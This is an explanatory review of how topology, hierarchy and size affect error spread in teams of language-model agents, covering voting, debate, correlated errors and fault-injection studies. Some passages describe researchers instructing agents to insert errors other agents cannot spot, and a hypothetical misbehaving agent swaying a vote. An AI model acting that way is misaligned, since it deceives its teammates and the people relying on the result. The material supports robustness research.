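# How communication patterns, hierarchy and team size affect the spread of errors in teams of language-model agents

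## Agent teams, their communication patterns and how errors are measured

A multi-agent system of language models is a group of programs, each built on a language model, that work on one task and send each other messages in ordinary text. Developers can put one member in charge of the others, have each member pass its work to the next, or let all members message each other. This choice can affect how far a mistake spreads. The next member may catch a misread number, or the number may reach the final document and appear to have the whole team's agreement. Researchers disagree about which arrangements stop mistakes and which spread them. Some of the disagreement is factual, but some arises because teams with the same label can have different communication links and studies of robustness can measure different things.

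### What agents do and what they send each other

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) describe an agent by four components: the model that does the reasoning, a set of actions (calls to tools such as a web search), a memory, and a rule that turns the history into the next action. At each step, the agent picks an action, the environment returns an observation, and the software adds both to the history. An agent looking up a company's revenue might open the annual filing, search for the right table, read off a number and write it down. An error at any step stays in the history, and later steps build on it.

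People build teams of agents for much the same reasons that they build teams of people. The survey *Multi-Agent Collaboration Mechanisms* (Tran, Dao and colleagues, 2025) lists the expected gains: agents can work on parts of a task at the same time, hold more material together than one agent can, and each have instructions for a speciality. Kim and colleagues add that agents can check one another. The survey also credits multi-agent systems in general with reliability, since another agent can take over when one fails. That argument works best for a component that stops responding. An agent that misreads a table keeps answering just as fluently, so nobody knows that its work needs reassigning. Tran and colleagues also warn of cascading hallucinations, in which one erroneous output leads to further mistakes.

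Errors travel between agents in messages. *Cut the Crap* (Zhang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) treats a team as a graph with agents as nodes. Each link carries the content of a message and an operation, such as a task assignment or a request, so an agent can pass on a wrong fact or a wrong instruction. A teammate also sees only what the sender chose to write, whereas a single agent has its whole history in view. Kim and colleagues call this lossy compression, and the resulting burden a coordination tax. For example, a message that reads "revenue rose 110% to 840 million" does not show which table the number came from. A recipient who wants to check it has to open the filing and repeat work that the team had divided up to avoid duplication.

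### Five patterns

For example, five agents might write a financial report on a manufacturer whose revenue rose from 400 to 480 million dollars, but one agent misreads 480 as 840.

In an independent team, the five agents exchange no messages, so there are no links between them. Each agent writes its own report, and a program or another call to the model combines the results, for instance by taking the revenue figure that most reports give.

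A chain of five agents has four links. The first agent extracts the figures, the second computes growth rates, the third compares the company with its competitors, the fourth writes the text and the fifth edits it. Each sees only what the previous agent passed on. The 840 becomes growth of 110%, and then a sentence about the fastest-growing company in the sector. The draft that reaches the editor may no longer contain the 840.

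A centralized team also has four links, each connecting a worker to a single coordinator. The coordinator assigns revenue, costs, debt and competitors to one worker each and combines their results. The workers do not talk to each other. The coordinator can question the 840 figure, but it can also send it to the other three workers as a premise for their parts.

A hierarchical team has levels of authority. A chief editor might direct two section heads, each with one analyst, which again makes four links. An analyst's 840 has to go through a section head before it reaches the chief.

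In a fully connected team, each agent reads what every other agent writes, so a team of five has ten communicating pairs. When one agent writes the 840, the other four see it immediately, and any of them may object to it or copy it.

| Pattern | Links among 5 agents | Links among n agents | Steps between the two most distant of the 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 0 | no path |
| Chain | 4 | n − 1 | 4 |
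| Centralized | 4 | n − 1 | 2 |
| Hierarchical (1 chief, 2 heads, 2 analysts) | 4 | n − 1 | 4 |
| Fully connected | 10 | n(n − 1)/2 | 1 |

Density is the share of possible links that a team contains. The chain, the centralized team and the hierarchy each have n − 1 links for n agents, so all three have a density of 2/n, and a finding about "sparse" teams may concern any of them. Their density falls from 40% with five agents to 10% with twenty. A fully connected team of twenty needs 190 links.

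A diagram of the links between agents doesn't show the order in which they speak. In the scheme of Zhang and colleagues, agents take turns within a round, and the links of that round may not form a loop. In a fully connected team of five, the first speaker has therefore read nothing from its colleagues, while the last has read four messages. The first speaker sees what the others wrote only if there is another round. If the team stops after one round, its agents have passed on ten of the twenty possible one-way messages, and the last speaker has seen about as much as a coordinator would. Zhang and colleagues note that systems typically produce the team's answer by a vote or through a summarizer agent, which acts as a central agent at the end even if the team's members are otherwise equal.

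### The same name for different teams

"Hierarchical" is the most misleading of the labels. Huang and colleagues, who study teams with faulty agents, apply it to a team of three in which A instructs B and C, and B and C also talk to each other. Every pair in that team is linked, so it is a fully connected team if one ignores who instructs whom. It is closer to what Kim and colleagues call hybrid, which combines hierarchical control with communication between peers. Many readers would call a coordinator with workers below it a small hierarchy, but Kim and colleagues call it centralized. The five-agent hierarchy above is also a chain (analyst, head, chief, head, analyst) with the chief in the middle. Some systems labeled "flat" contain only two agents, which can have only one link between them, so a chain, a star and a fully connected team are the same at that size.

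Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Know the Shape, Find the Fault*, use different names for the patterns, taken from an earlier survey: layered, centralized, decentralized and shared message pool. In their layered teams, information moves forward only, as in a chain. In a shared message pool, agents post to and read from a common board. Liu and colleagues distinguish this from a decentralized team, although it resembles a fully connected one, and their data give some support for the distinction. In 851 traces (records of what agents wrote and did in a run), shared pools showed more departures from the specification and more inconsistency than the overall pattern would predict. Layered teams more often lost facts, and centralized teams had more trouble with verification. In the other runs that Liu and colleagues collected, agents strayed from their roles notably often in decentralized teams.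 One trace can carry several failure labels, so the significance test behind the main result is less reliable than its tiny p-value suggests. The topology may also be correlated with the software that produced the run. However, the tendencies reappeared in 408 runs for which the group used one common program.

### Where an error starts and who could notice it

An error can arise by itself, or an experimenter can plant it. Liu and colleagues separate the two. The 851 traces contain natural failures, and a further 961 come from runs in which researchers injected faults. One natural failure occurred while a team was building a file-transfer tool. The reviewer agent asked for support for interrupted transfers and a check on incomplete files. The tester added tests for an unrelated function that squares numbers, and the next review accepted them. It would be hard to find a single false statement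 in that exchange that someone could have planted.

Experimenters who inject an error know exactly where and when it began, and can run the same task without it. But they have to choose what kind of error to plant. An agent instructed to keep asserting a falsehood will resist correction, whereas an agent that made a slip may accept correction at once. Copies of one model may also misread the same confusing table in the same way, which a single planted error does not reproduce. The main limitation is that injection measures how often an error survives once it exists. How often a team delivers wrong reports also depends on how often errors arise, and the communication pattern can affect both rates.

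Whether anyone can notice an error depends on how the team divides its work. If all five agents read the filing and report the revenue, the 840 visibly conflicts with four readings of 480. If one agent handles revenue and the others handle costs, debt, competitors and text, no other agent reads the revenue figure. To catch the error, someone has to return to the filing or notice that revenue minus costs does not equal the profit in another section. Kim and colleagues argue that evaluations of agent teams have relied mostly on tasks without extended interaction with an environment, where voting can correct errors, and that such results are misleading about longer work in which errors build on each other. Results for teams whose agents all do the same work should not be assumed to hold for teams that split it up, or the reverse.

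Researchers met these questions in experiments with people more than seventy years ago. Alex Bavelas of MIT had developed a mathematics of group structures. His doctoral student Leavitt (1949), in *Some Effects of Certain Communication Patterns Upon Group Performance*, the thesis behind a better-known article of 1951, put a hundred undergraduates into groups of five who could pass written cards only through the slots he left open. Five groups worked in a circle, five in a chain, five in a Y and five in a wheel, the centralized pattern. In each of fifteen trials, every student held a card with five of six symbols, and the group had to find the one symbol that all five cards shared. Circle groups made the most errors, 16.6 on average, but corrected 61% of them. Chain groups averaged 9.8 and corrected 37%. Circle members more often wrote back that an answer was impossible because the symbol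 was missing from their own card. Leavitt suggested that people at the edge of a more centralized pattern come to see themselves as subordinates and accept what they receive. In one wheel group, the central man mistook incoming information for answers and sent it out as such. Leavitt called this kind of misreading a "real" error and the wrong switches that others then threw "false" errors, but he could not tell the two apart in his records. That group alone made 34 of the wheel's 49 errors. Because of it, his averages imply that the wheel corrected 78% of its errors, which contradicts his statement that the circle corrected the largest share. With five groups per pattern and wide variation among them, the figures are suggestive at best.

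### Four measurements that can disagree

Leavitt's circle groups corrected a much larger share of their errors than his chain groups did, but both ended with about the same number of uncorrected errors, 6.4 and 6.2 per group. Comparisons of language-model teams can also depend on how errors are measured, and there are more measurements to choose from.

Suppose an experimenter has two teams write a hundred financial reports, once undisturbed and once with a false revenue figure in one agent's message. Each report counts as right or wrong. One agent of the same model, working alone and undisturbed, gets 80 right. These numbers are invented but plausible.

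| Measurement | Fully connected team | Chain | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop in task score | from 90 right to 80: 10 points | from 70 right to 64: 6 points | chain |
| Right answers that flipped to wrong | 12 of 90: 13% | 14 of 70: 20% | fully connected |
| Error coverage | 4 of 5 agents: 80% | 2 of 5 agents: 40% | chain |
| Undisturbed errors relative to a single agent | 10 against 20: 0.5 | 30 against 20: 1.5 | fully connected |

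The drop in task score is a net figure, so gains can hide losses. When the false figure was added to the chain, 14 reports went from right to wrong, but 8 others went from wrong to right, perhaps because the model's answers vary from run to run, or because the strange number led it to recheck the filing. A team with a low initial score also has less room to drop. The share of flipped answers avoids both problems because it covers only reports that were right before. Random variation will still flip some of those, and experimenters can estimate how many by repeating the run without the false figure.

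Error coverage is the share of agents that have adopted the false claim, either by asserting it or by relying on it in their own output. An agent that quotes the 840 figure to dispute it has not adopted it. In the fully connected team, four agents put the figure into their drafts before the fifth opened the filing. Coverage was therefore high, but the damage was modest because the fifth agent's correction came in time in most runs. In the chain, the experimenter placed the error with the fourth agent, so only the fourth and fifth could adopt it. If the first agent's message had contained the same figure, it could have reached all five. Interpreting a coverage value therefore requires knowing where the error started and when coverage was measured.

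The ratio of a team's errors to a single agent's is a way to judge whether the team was worth building, and it requires no injected error. The ratio can make a team look worse or better than it is, depending on how good the single agent is. A rise from 1% wrong to 3% triples the errors but adds two wrong reports in a hundred, while a rise from 40% to 60% gives a ratio of only 1.5 and adds twenty. Kim and colleagues report factors of 17.2 for independent teams and 4.4 for centralized teams, but these estimate the extra work that coordination failures cause during a run. They don't mean that the teams gave 17 or 4 times as many wrong final answers as a single agent. Five agents can also easily use several times the computation of one, so Kim and colleagues set the same limit on total computation for the team and the single agent. A difference between them then reflects coordination and not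 merely how much computation each had.

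## The case for more agents: independent attempts can outvote a mistake

A team with five times the computation of a single agent can make five attempts at the same question. If the attempts go wrong in different ways, comparing them removes errors without anyone having to know beforehand which attempt is faulty. In the financial-report example, four readings of 480 outvote the single reading of 840.

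### What a majority does to the error rate

Suppose n agents answer a yes-or-no question, each is right with probability p, and one agent's error makes another's no more likely. If n is odd, the majority is right with probability

P(n) = Σ C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k), for k from (n + 1)/2 to n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k agents from n. With three agents and p = 0.65, either all three are right (0.2746) or exactly two are (0.4436), which makes 0.718 in total. Five agents reach 0.765. Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, use the same formula as a benchmark and settle ties by a fair coin toss. Under that rule an even-sized team does no better than a team with one member fewer, so a second agent adds nothing and a fourth adds nothing to three. To reach 90% at p = 0.65, a team needs 17 independent votes.

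If each voter is right less than half the time, the formula gives a larger team a lower chance of a correct majority. Three voters who are each right with probability 0.40 produce a correct majority with probability 0.352, and adding two more voters lowers that probability further.

| Accuracy of each agent | One agent | Three | Five | Very many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 on every question | 0.650 | 0.718 | 0.765 | 1 |
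| 0.40 on every question | 0.400 | 0.352 | 0.317 | 0 |
| 0.90 on half the questions, 0.40 on the rest | 0.650 | 0.662 | 0.654 | 0.500 |

The last row describes real models better than the first, because real models usually get some questions right and others wrong. Average accuracy in that row is also 0.65, but voting barely helps and eventually hurts. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) shows that the accuracy of voting over many samples from one model converges to the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is right.

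Voting works better when wrong answers differ. The 0.352 accuracy assumes only two possible answers, so all the agents who are wrong agree. But agents who misread a figure in a table may each come up with a different number, and the right answer then needs only to be more common than any single wrong one. If no two wrong answers match, and the team picks at random when all three answers differ, three agents with an accuracy of 0.40 reach 0.496.

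### Reliability amplification

In 2016 Paul Christiano applied this reasoning to alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. He had proposed combining many fast, weak agents into a slower and stronger one, but realized that the combination could be less reliable than its parts. If a result depends on ten decisions and each goes wrong 1% of the time, the result goes wrong almost 10% of the time. His remedy, which he called reliability amplification, starts with three copies of an agent that misbehaves with a small probability ε. The copies talk, each proposes an action, and each votes for every proposal it approves of. The procedure then picks at random among the proposals with the most approvals. The probability that two of the three copies misbehave is on the order of ε². For an ordinary computation with an error rate of 1%, taking the majority result of three runs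 lowers the rate to about 0.03%.

Christiano also explained why agents are harder to protect than ordinary computations. An agent might choose at random among 99 good answers and one bad one. If its copies cannot recognize each other's good answers, no vote can push the failure rate below 1%. Sequences of actions are even harder to protect, because an agent may propose a first step as part of a plan that only it knows. If the team votes for that step and the agent later fails, the others cannot continue, so the team needs a plan that all its members share. A misbehaving agent that is much more capable than the other two could also influence the choice between their proposals. Finally, voting under this scheme requires ε to be small for every input. On a question that most copies get wrong, a vote raises the failure rate, as in the second row of the table.

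### Debating and sampling

Du, Li and colleagues (2023) tested debate among several copies of ChatGPT in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*. Each copy first answered alone, then read the others' answers and wrote a new one. In one example about a treasure chest, one agent arrived at 225 gems and the other at 595. The first moved to 560 after reading the other's solution, and then to the correct 595. Most experiments used three agents and two rounds. On arithmetic, a single agent scored 67.0%, a majority vote 69.0% and debate 81.8%. On grade-school word problems the figures were 77%, 81% and 85%, with error margins of about four points each, so the advantage of debate over voting is uncertain there. Debate also takes more computation than a vote among the same number of agents, because each agent answers again after reading the others' answers.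 But in some cases debate produced the right answer even though every agent began with a wrong one, which a vote on the initial answers could not have done.

Later measurements found less benefit from the conversation itself. In *Debate or Vote* (2025), small Qwen models debated in fully connected teams for five rounds, and the average accuracy of the individual agents fell from 77.4% to 72.9% on word problems and from 49.4% to 40.5% on formal logic. Accuracy rose on only one of the seven datasets, a set of common-sense questions, and by about one point. The paper models debate as a martingale, a process whose expected next value equals its current value, so agents change their answers but do not become more accurate on average. The nine-point fall on formal logic is worse than that model predicts, so agents can evidently persuade each other into errors. A vote over the agents can still be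 more accurate than the average agent, and most of debate's gains come from the vote, according to the literature review in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026).

In *More Agents Is All You Need*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) put the same question to a model up to 40 times, with no conversation between the attempts, and took the most frequent answer. For computer code, where no two answers match exactly, they chose the program with the greatest total similarity to the others. They averaged their results over ten runs.

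| Model | Word problems: one sample | 40 samples | General knowledge (MMLU): one sample | 40 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-13B | 35% | 59% | 42% | 51% |
| Llama2-70B | 54% | 74% | 55% | 60% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 73% | 85% | 59% | 70% |

With 40 samples, the smallest model did better than a single sample from a model five times its size. Its accuracy started at 35% and could not have risen if the two-answer formula applied to every question. Word problems have numerical answers, so the wrong answers can be split among many numbers. Gains were much smaller on other tasks, such as tracking the state of a chess game, where Llama2-70B went from 12% to 13%. In the same experiments, debate did badly at writing code. GPT-3.5-Turbo solved 67% of the problems alone, 73% with voting and 18% with debate, and the Llama models solved none after debating. Li and colleagues explain that the code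 lost its coherence when it was assembled from several agents' answers. They also found that voting helped weaker models more, so the much stronger models of 2026 may not improve as much.

Voting has also worked for agents that use tools. In *Aviary* (2024), it raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points on multiple-choice questions about biological sequences and the scientific literature, after the researchers had removed failed runs and runs in which the agent was unsure. Voting also offers some protection against faulty members. In *An Electoral Approach to Diversify LLM-based Multi-Agent Collective Decision-Making* (2024), accuracy under most voting rules held up until four agents had become unreliable, then fell toward 25%, the level of guessing among four options. The returns diminish as the group grows. In *EMS* (2026), enlarging a pool of voters from 9 to 13 raised accuracy on hard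 science questions by 1.52% but used 29.9% more tokens.

### A thousand agents

Qian and colleagues wanted to know whether teams that build on each other's work could keep improving beyond the point where voting levels off. *Scaling Large Language Model-based Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2024) describes a system in which an agent at each node of a network produces a piece of work, and a critic on each link tells the next agent how to improve it. Information only moves forward, and agents pass on the finished piece without the conversation behind it, which keeps the amount of text manageable. The researchers tested chains, stars, trees, layered networks, fully connected networks (which they call meshes) and random networks. They used GPT-3.5 throughout, on tasks in general knowledge, programming, software development and creative writing.

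They enlarged the networks from 1 node to 64. The title of largest team depends on how one counts: a mesh of 64 nodes has 2,016 links with a critic on each, so it contains 2,080 agents, of which 64 produce work. Quality rose slowly at first, then quickly, and then levelled off. Qian and colleagues call this a collaborative scaling law and describe it with a logistic curve,

quality = δ + γ / (1 + e^(−β(log n − α))),

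in which n is the number of nodes, δ the starting level, γ the total gain, α the place of the steepest rise and β its steepness. They recommend about 16 nodes as a reasonable size and report that most networks stop improving at around a hundred agents. The evidence for a law is thin. Doubling from 1 to 64 gives seven sizes, and the curve has four adjustable parameters for each topology. The pieces of work also became 7.5 times longer between 1 and 16 nodes, and Qian and colleagues acknowledge that longer pieces do better on some of their measures.

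Their most surprising result is that random networks scored higher on average (0.652) than meshes (0.632) or chains (0.608), and took about 52% less time than meshes. They suggest that a mesh overloads agents with information, while a few random shortcuts keep distant agents in touch. However, the comparison used about four nodes by default. A connected random network of that size has at most three fewer links than a mesh, which leaves little room for distant agents or shortcuts. The significance tests compare each network with the chain, so they do not establish that random networks beat meshes.

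In the tests by Qian and colleagues, one agent reasoning step by step solved 61% of the programming problems, more than any of the six networks. It scored only 35% on general knowledge, whereas Li and colleagues got 59% from a single GPT-3.5 sample on the same benchmark, so the prompts, questions or scoring must have differed. That may explain why voting added just 0.9% in Qian and colleagues' tests and stopped helping at about eight agents. Li and colleagues reached 70% with 40 votes, slightly above the best of the networks.

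Large teams can also fail outright. *AgentsNet* (2025) put up to 100 copies of Gemini 2.0 Flash into networks where agents could message only their neighbors and had to solve problems together, such as electing a leader or agreeing on a value. At 100 agents, success dropped to nearly zero. The problem grows with the team in these tasks because every additional agent must be coordinated, whereas Qian and colleagues gave larger teams the same problem as smaller ones.

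### A vote at every step

Voting on final answers helps little on long tasks, because an early mistake spoils everything after it. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used voting at each step instead. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves, so a model that errs once in a thousand moves would make about a thousand mistakes.

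Each agent in their system makes exactly one move. It receives the rules, the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and returns the next move with the resulting position. Several copies do this independently until one answer leads every other by k votes. The winning position then goes to the next group. In terms of communication patterns, the system is a chain of more than a million positions with a small independent team at each. If a right answer with probability p competes with a single wrong one, the right one wins with probability

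1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

If each attempt at a step is right with probability p = 0.999 and the winning answer must lead by k = 3 votes, the vote goes wrong about once in a billion steps, so the chance of any error in the whole puzzle is about 0.1%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. If each agent is given several moves at once, the computation needed rises exponentially with the number of moves, because long sequences rarely match from one sample to the next.

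Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model, with k = 3. They discarded answers that were longer than 750 tokens or had the wrong format, since both problems tended to occur when the model's reasoning had gone wrong. The system completed the puzzle without an error. Most steps needed only a few votes, but one needed 18. In two of the published samples from that step, the model mistook the bottom disk on a peg for the top one and proposed the same illegal move. It wrote the new position differently each time, putting the disk at the start of the list in one answer and at the end in the other. The system counted only exact matches as votes for the same answer, so it counted these two separately, which helped the correct answer win.

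The puzzle suits this method unusually well. The prompt contains a strategy that determines every move, a short list describes the entire situation, and each step has exactly one right answer that a program can compare character by character. Meyerson and colleagues chose this setup to separate carrying out a plan from devising one. They also ran a smaller experiment in which agents voted both on how to break up a multiplication problem and on the results. With enough votes, the system solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and 95% of those with two six-digit numbers. They write that it is an open question whether important tasks outside arithmetic and puzzles break down so neatly.

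Voting among more samples does not seem to help with web browsing. *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026) tested agents that sample several possible next actions on a website and carry out the most common one. On one benchmark, going from 10 samples to 20 made almost no difference. On another, success fell from 22.6% with one sample to 15.1% with 20. This is probably because agents describe the same sensible action in different words, which splits the vote, much as in Christiano's case of 99 good answers that don't match each other.

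### Copies that make the same mistake

All of this arithmetic depends on agents erring separately, and copies of one model have the same training and the same weaknesses. Even in the Hanoi run, the first two votes were both wrong more often than independent errors would allow. Statisticians describe the loss with an effective number of voters,

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the average correlation between the agents' errors. If ρ is 0, ten voters count as ten, and if it is 1, they count as one. Anywhere in between, the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, however many agents join. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) derives the same limit from the variance of the vote, which approaches p(1 − p)ρ and stays there. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) contains a proof that, under uniform correlation, the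 probability of a wrong decision can also have a floor.

In recent measurements, panels of models that judge other models' answers were worth far fewer independent votes than they had members. Judging answers is a narrower job than most teams have. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models from seven developers had an average error correlation of 0.391 and counted as 2.18 independent voters. An unlimited panel of that kind would count as 2.56. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges had a lower correlation of 0.206 and were worth 3.51 votes, even when they agreed unanimously. Sixteen judges from five model families were worth about 4.7.

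The effective number can still make a team look better than it is. In the last row of the table above, agents are right 90% of the time on half the questions and 40% of the time on the rest. The correlation is about 0.27 and the effective number can rise to 3.6, but accuracy falls toward 50% as voters are added. This is because the majority tends to be wrong on half the questions, and extra votes make a wrong majority more likely on those questions.

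### Whether mixing models helps

The obvious response is to build the team from different models. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* cites earlier findings that averaging one person's repeated guesses helps less than averaging guesses from several people. Asking the same person to guess again from a different premise makes up part of the difference. For language models, Meyerson and colleagues suggest both using different models and rewording the prompt for each copy.

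*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares the mistakes of 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on the first leaderboard, where random choice would give 33%. On the second, the figures were 42% and 13%. Pairs from the same developer or with the same architecture agreed more often, which supports mixing models that differ in both. But accurate models also agreed more with each other, even after controlling for developer and architecture, so the models a team would most like to combine tend to make the most similar errors. Some of this agreement could come from mistakes in the answer key, since two models that both gave the right answer would then count as sharing an error, but this is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

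A mixed team benefits more from careful selection of its models than from size. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, a random pair of judges counted as 1.45 voters on average and the best pair as 1.72. The best group of five counted as 2.17, practically the same as all nine. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro raised the panel's accuracy from 72.0% to 73.3%. To get these gains, a developer has to test the models on questions with known answers and measure which ones err on the same questions.

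The clearest result against simply polling many models comes from *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), in which a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, while the best single model reached 90.5%. The models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Weak models alone would not explain the vote's lower score, because fifteen independent voters who are each right 70% of the time would reach about 95%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions. A majority vote misses that answer when the other models agree on a mistake, but an agent that checks their answers against the text of the law might find it.

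## The case for hierarchy: a higher-level agent can catch a worker's mistake

The argument for putting one agent above the others is that if it sees several workers' outputs before anything is final, it can reject or repair a mistake that no worker could have noticed alone. Unlike a vote, which only counts answers, a coordinator can check them against the source, side with a minority or send a piece of work back. In the financial-report example, a chief editor with the revenue, cost and profit sections can see that the 840 does not fit. Members of a fully connected team see the same sections, but none of them is responsible for the whole report.

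### One faulty agent in six systems

*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested this by making one agent faulty in each of six existing systems. It grouped the systems into three structures. In linear systems, messages go one way along a chain. In flat systems, agents talk back and forth as equals. In hierarchical systems, a higher-level agent instructs lower-level agents, which also discuss the work with each other.

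| System | Structure | Agents | Faulty agent | Agent that delivers the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | linear | 5 | code engineer | test engineer |
| Self-collaboration | linear | 3 | coder | tester |
| Camel | flat | 2 | assistant | "user" (also an agent) |
| SPP | flat | 2 to 5 | programmer | assistant |
| MAD | hierarchical | 3 | one of two debaters | judge |
| AgentVerse | hierarchical | 4 | solver | critic |

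Four of the systems worked on four tasks: writing 164 Python functions, answering 50 arithmetic questions with hidden traps, translating 100 sentences that require common sense, and judging which of two chatbots had given the better answer in 80 comparisons. In the last task, called text evaluation, agents earned points for agreeing with human judges. Self-collaboration and SPP did only the programming. All scores run from 0 to 100.

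Huang and colleagues made agents faulty in two ways. In the first, a language model rewrote the agent's profile, the standing instructions for its role, so that the agent kept doing its job but added errors that the other agents would find hard to spot. In the second, software intercepted every message from the agent and replaced a fifth of the lines or sentences with wrong ones. The second method gives much better control over the error rate. When the researchers used profiles to ask for errors in 20% of code lines, GPT-3.5 agents put them in 1.6% of lines on average. The researchers did not tell the other agents that one of them was faulty.

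| | Linear | Flat | Hierarchical |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, no fault | 55.6 | 54.4 | 53.0 |
| GPT-3.5, profile rewritten | 38.2 | 43.9 | 46.6 |
| GPT-3.5, messages altered | 38.3 | 40.3 | 48.1 |
| GPT-4o, no fault | 67.2 | 67.5 | 67.8 |
| GPT-4o, profile rewritten | 30.1 | 56.9 | 60.8 |
| GPT-4o, messages altered | 44.1 | 60.5 | 64.0 |
| Average drop | 23.7 | 10.5 | 5.5 |

The three structures have similar scores when undisturbed, and the hierarchical systems lose least in all four comparisons. Huang and colleagues give the average drops as percentages in their summary, but they are points on the 100-point scale. With GPT-3.5, the hierarchical group lost 12.1% of its undisturbed score after a profile was rewritten and 9.2% after messages were altered. The largest drop, from 67.2 to 30.1, came with GPT-4o, the stronger model. They attribute this to GPT-4o being better at following instructions,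 including the instruction to make errors that nobody notices.

Hierarchical systems also held up better when messages were more heavily corrupted. When the software corrupted 60% of the lines in every message from the faulty agent, the programming scores of the linear and flat systems on GPT-3.5 fell to between 6.7 and 18.3. The hierarchical systems, AgentVerse and MAD, scored 37.8 and 47.4.

The task mattered about as much as the structure. Scores fell by an average of 22.6 points in programming, 9.9 in arithmetic, 5.4 in text evaluation and 4.7 in translation. A single wrong line can make a program fail its tests, whereas a translation with one wrong word still earns most of its score. The point loss in arithmetic understates the damage because the teams' starting scores were low. As a share of the starting score, the loss was about 23%, compared with 31% for programming.

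Some teams did better with a faulty member. Altered messages raised the score in 10 of the 36 combinations of system, task and model, and a rewritten profile did so in one. The largest gain was 12.1%, for MAD on text evaluation with GPT-3.5. Huang and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that an obvious error can prompt an agent to recheck work that was already wrong. In one case, a function for Fibonacci numbers contained a bug, and the software planted another just below it. The second agent complained only about the planted bug, but the rewritten function had neither. The other explanation is that debaters built on the same model can get stuck repeating themselves until a strange message interrupts them. Chance may also have played a part, since each comparison in the text-evaluation set is worth 1.25 points. Seven of the ten gains from altered messages occurred in hierarchical systems,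 so the average drop of these systems is small partly because lucky gains offset losses.

### Rank or redundancy

Huang and colleagues attribute the result to a higher-level agent that always sees several versions of an answer from agents working on the same subtask. This leaves two possible causes, the higher-level agent and the multiple versions. In MAD, both debaters answer the same question, so if one is faulty, the judge still has a sound answer from the other. The tester in a chain receives one program from one coder and has nothing to compare it with. A vote among three solvers might have worked as well as a judge. Separating the two causes would require testing a coordinator whose workers all do different jobs, and a team whose workers all do the same job without a coordinator.

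The programming results for the individual systems, all with GPT-3.5 and altered messages, suggest that rank alone explains little.

| System | Structure | No fault | Code that runs but does the wrong thing | Code with broken syntax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | linear | 50.0 | 26.8 | 29.3 |
| Self-collaboration | linear | 76.2 | 40.9 | 75.6 |
| Camel | flat | 62.2 | 29.3 | 42.7 |
| SPP | flat | 65.2 | 34.8 | 28.7 |
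| MAD | hierarchical | 62.2 | 53.7 | 67.1 |
| AgentVerse | hierarchical | 72.6 | 49.4 | 43.3 |

The hierarchical AgentVerse and the linear MetaGPT both lost 23.2 points to the first kind of error. At this level of damage, the hierarchical group's advantage in programming comes mostly from MAD, the system with two answers to the same problem. With broken syntax, AgentVerse lost 29.3 points, while the Self-collaboration chain lost almost nothing because it runs its code through a compiler. In that case, a good tool for detecting the error helped more than a higher-level agent. The chain also recovered most of its losses from the first kind of error when Huang and colleagues added explicit checking to it.

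The averages by structure are also not quite comparable. Two of the six systems did only programming, the most fragile task, and neither is hierarchical. Programming makes up two fifths of the linear and flat averages but a quarter of the hierarchical one. For GPT-3.5 with altered messages, the published drops are 17.4 points for linear, 14.1 for flat and 4.9 for hierarchical systems. Weighting all four tasks equally changes these to 14.4, 9.7 and 4.9. The order stays the same, but the gap between flat and hierarchical teams in that condition shrinks by more than a third. On the three tasks other than programming, the flat system lost 2.4 points per task and the hierarchical ones lost 1.2.

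The systems also differ in team size and authority. One faulty agent is half of Camel's team and a fifth of MetaGPT's. Huang and colleagues classify Camel as flat, but its "user" agent gives instructions that its assistant follows. They also treat the user as the higher-level agent when they report that corrupting it did more damage than corrupting the assistant. They formally define a hierarchy as a tree in which orders only go down, which excludes the communication between subordinates shown in their own diagram.

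One of their additional tests comes closer to a fair comparison. They gave the arithmetic questions to two teams of four GPT-3.5 agents, one with a leader and three workers and one in which all four exchanged answers with each other. The score of the team with a leader fell from 36% to 30% with a rewritten profile and to 28% with altered messages. The fully connected team's score fell from 28% to 20% with a rewritten profile and to 16% with altered messages. The drops differ by two and four percentage points, which is one and two questions on a 50-question test. Most of the final gap between the teams existed before anyone planted an error. This is some evidence that a leader improves the team's arithmetic, but very weak evidence that a leader stops errors.

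Huang and colleagues repeated some of their tests with other models. With Llama 3.1 70B, hierarchical systems again lost the least. When an agent's profile was rewritten, they lost 9.2 points, compared with 37.8 for flat systems and 61.9 for linear ones. When messages were altered, hierarchical systems lost 20.5 points, linear systems 35.1 and flat systems 40.2. With o1-mini, a small reasoning model, the hierarchy lost 18 and 4 points on arithmetic, while linear teams lost up to 64. The advantage of hierarchical systems is therefore not limited to GPT models, though the order of flat and linear systems varies more. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier. Newer models program much better, so a tester or critic built on them may catch bugs that GPT-3.5 missed, and a faulty agent built on them may hide its bugs better.

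### Coordinators and turn-taking with newer models

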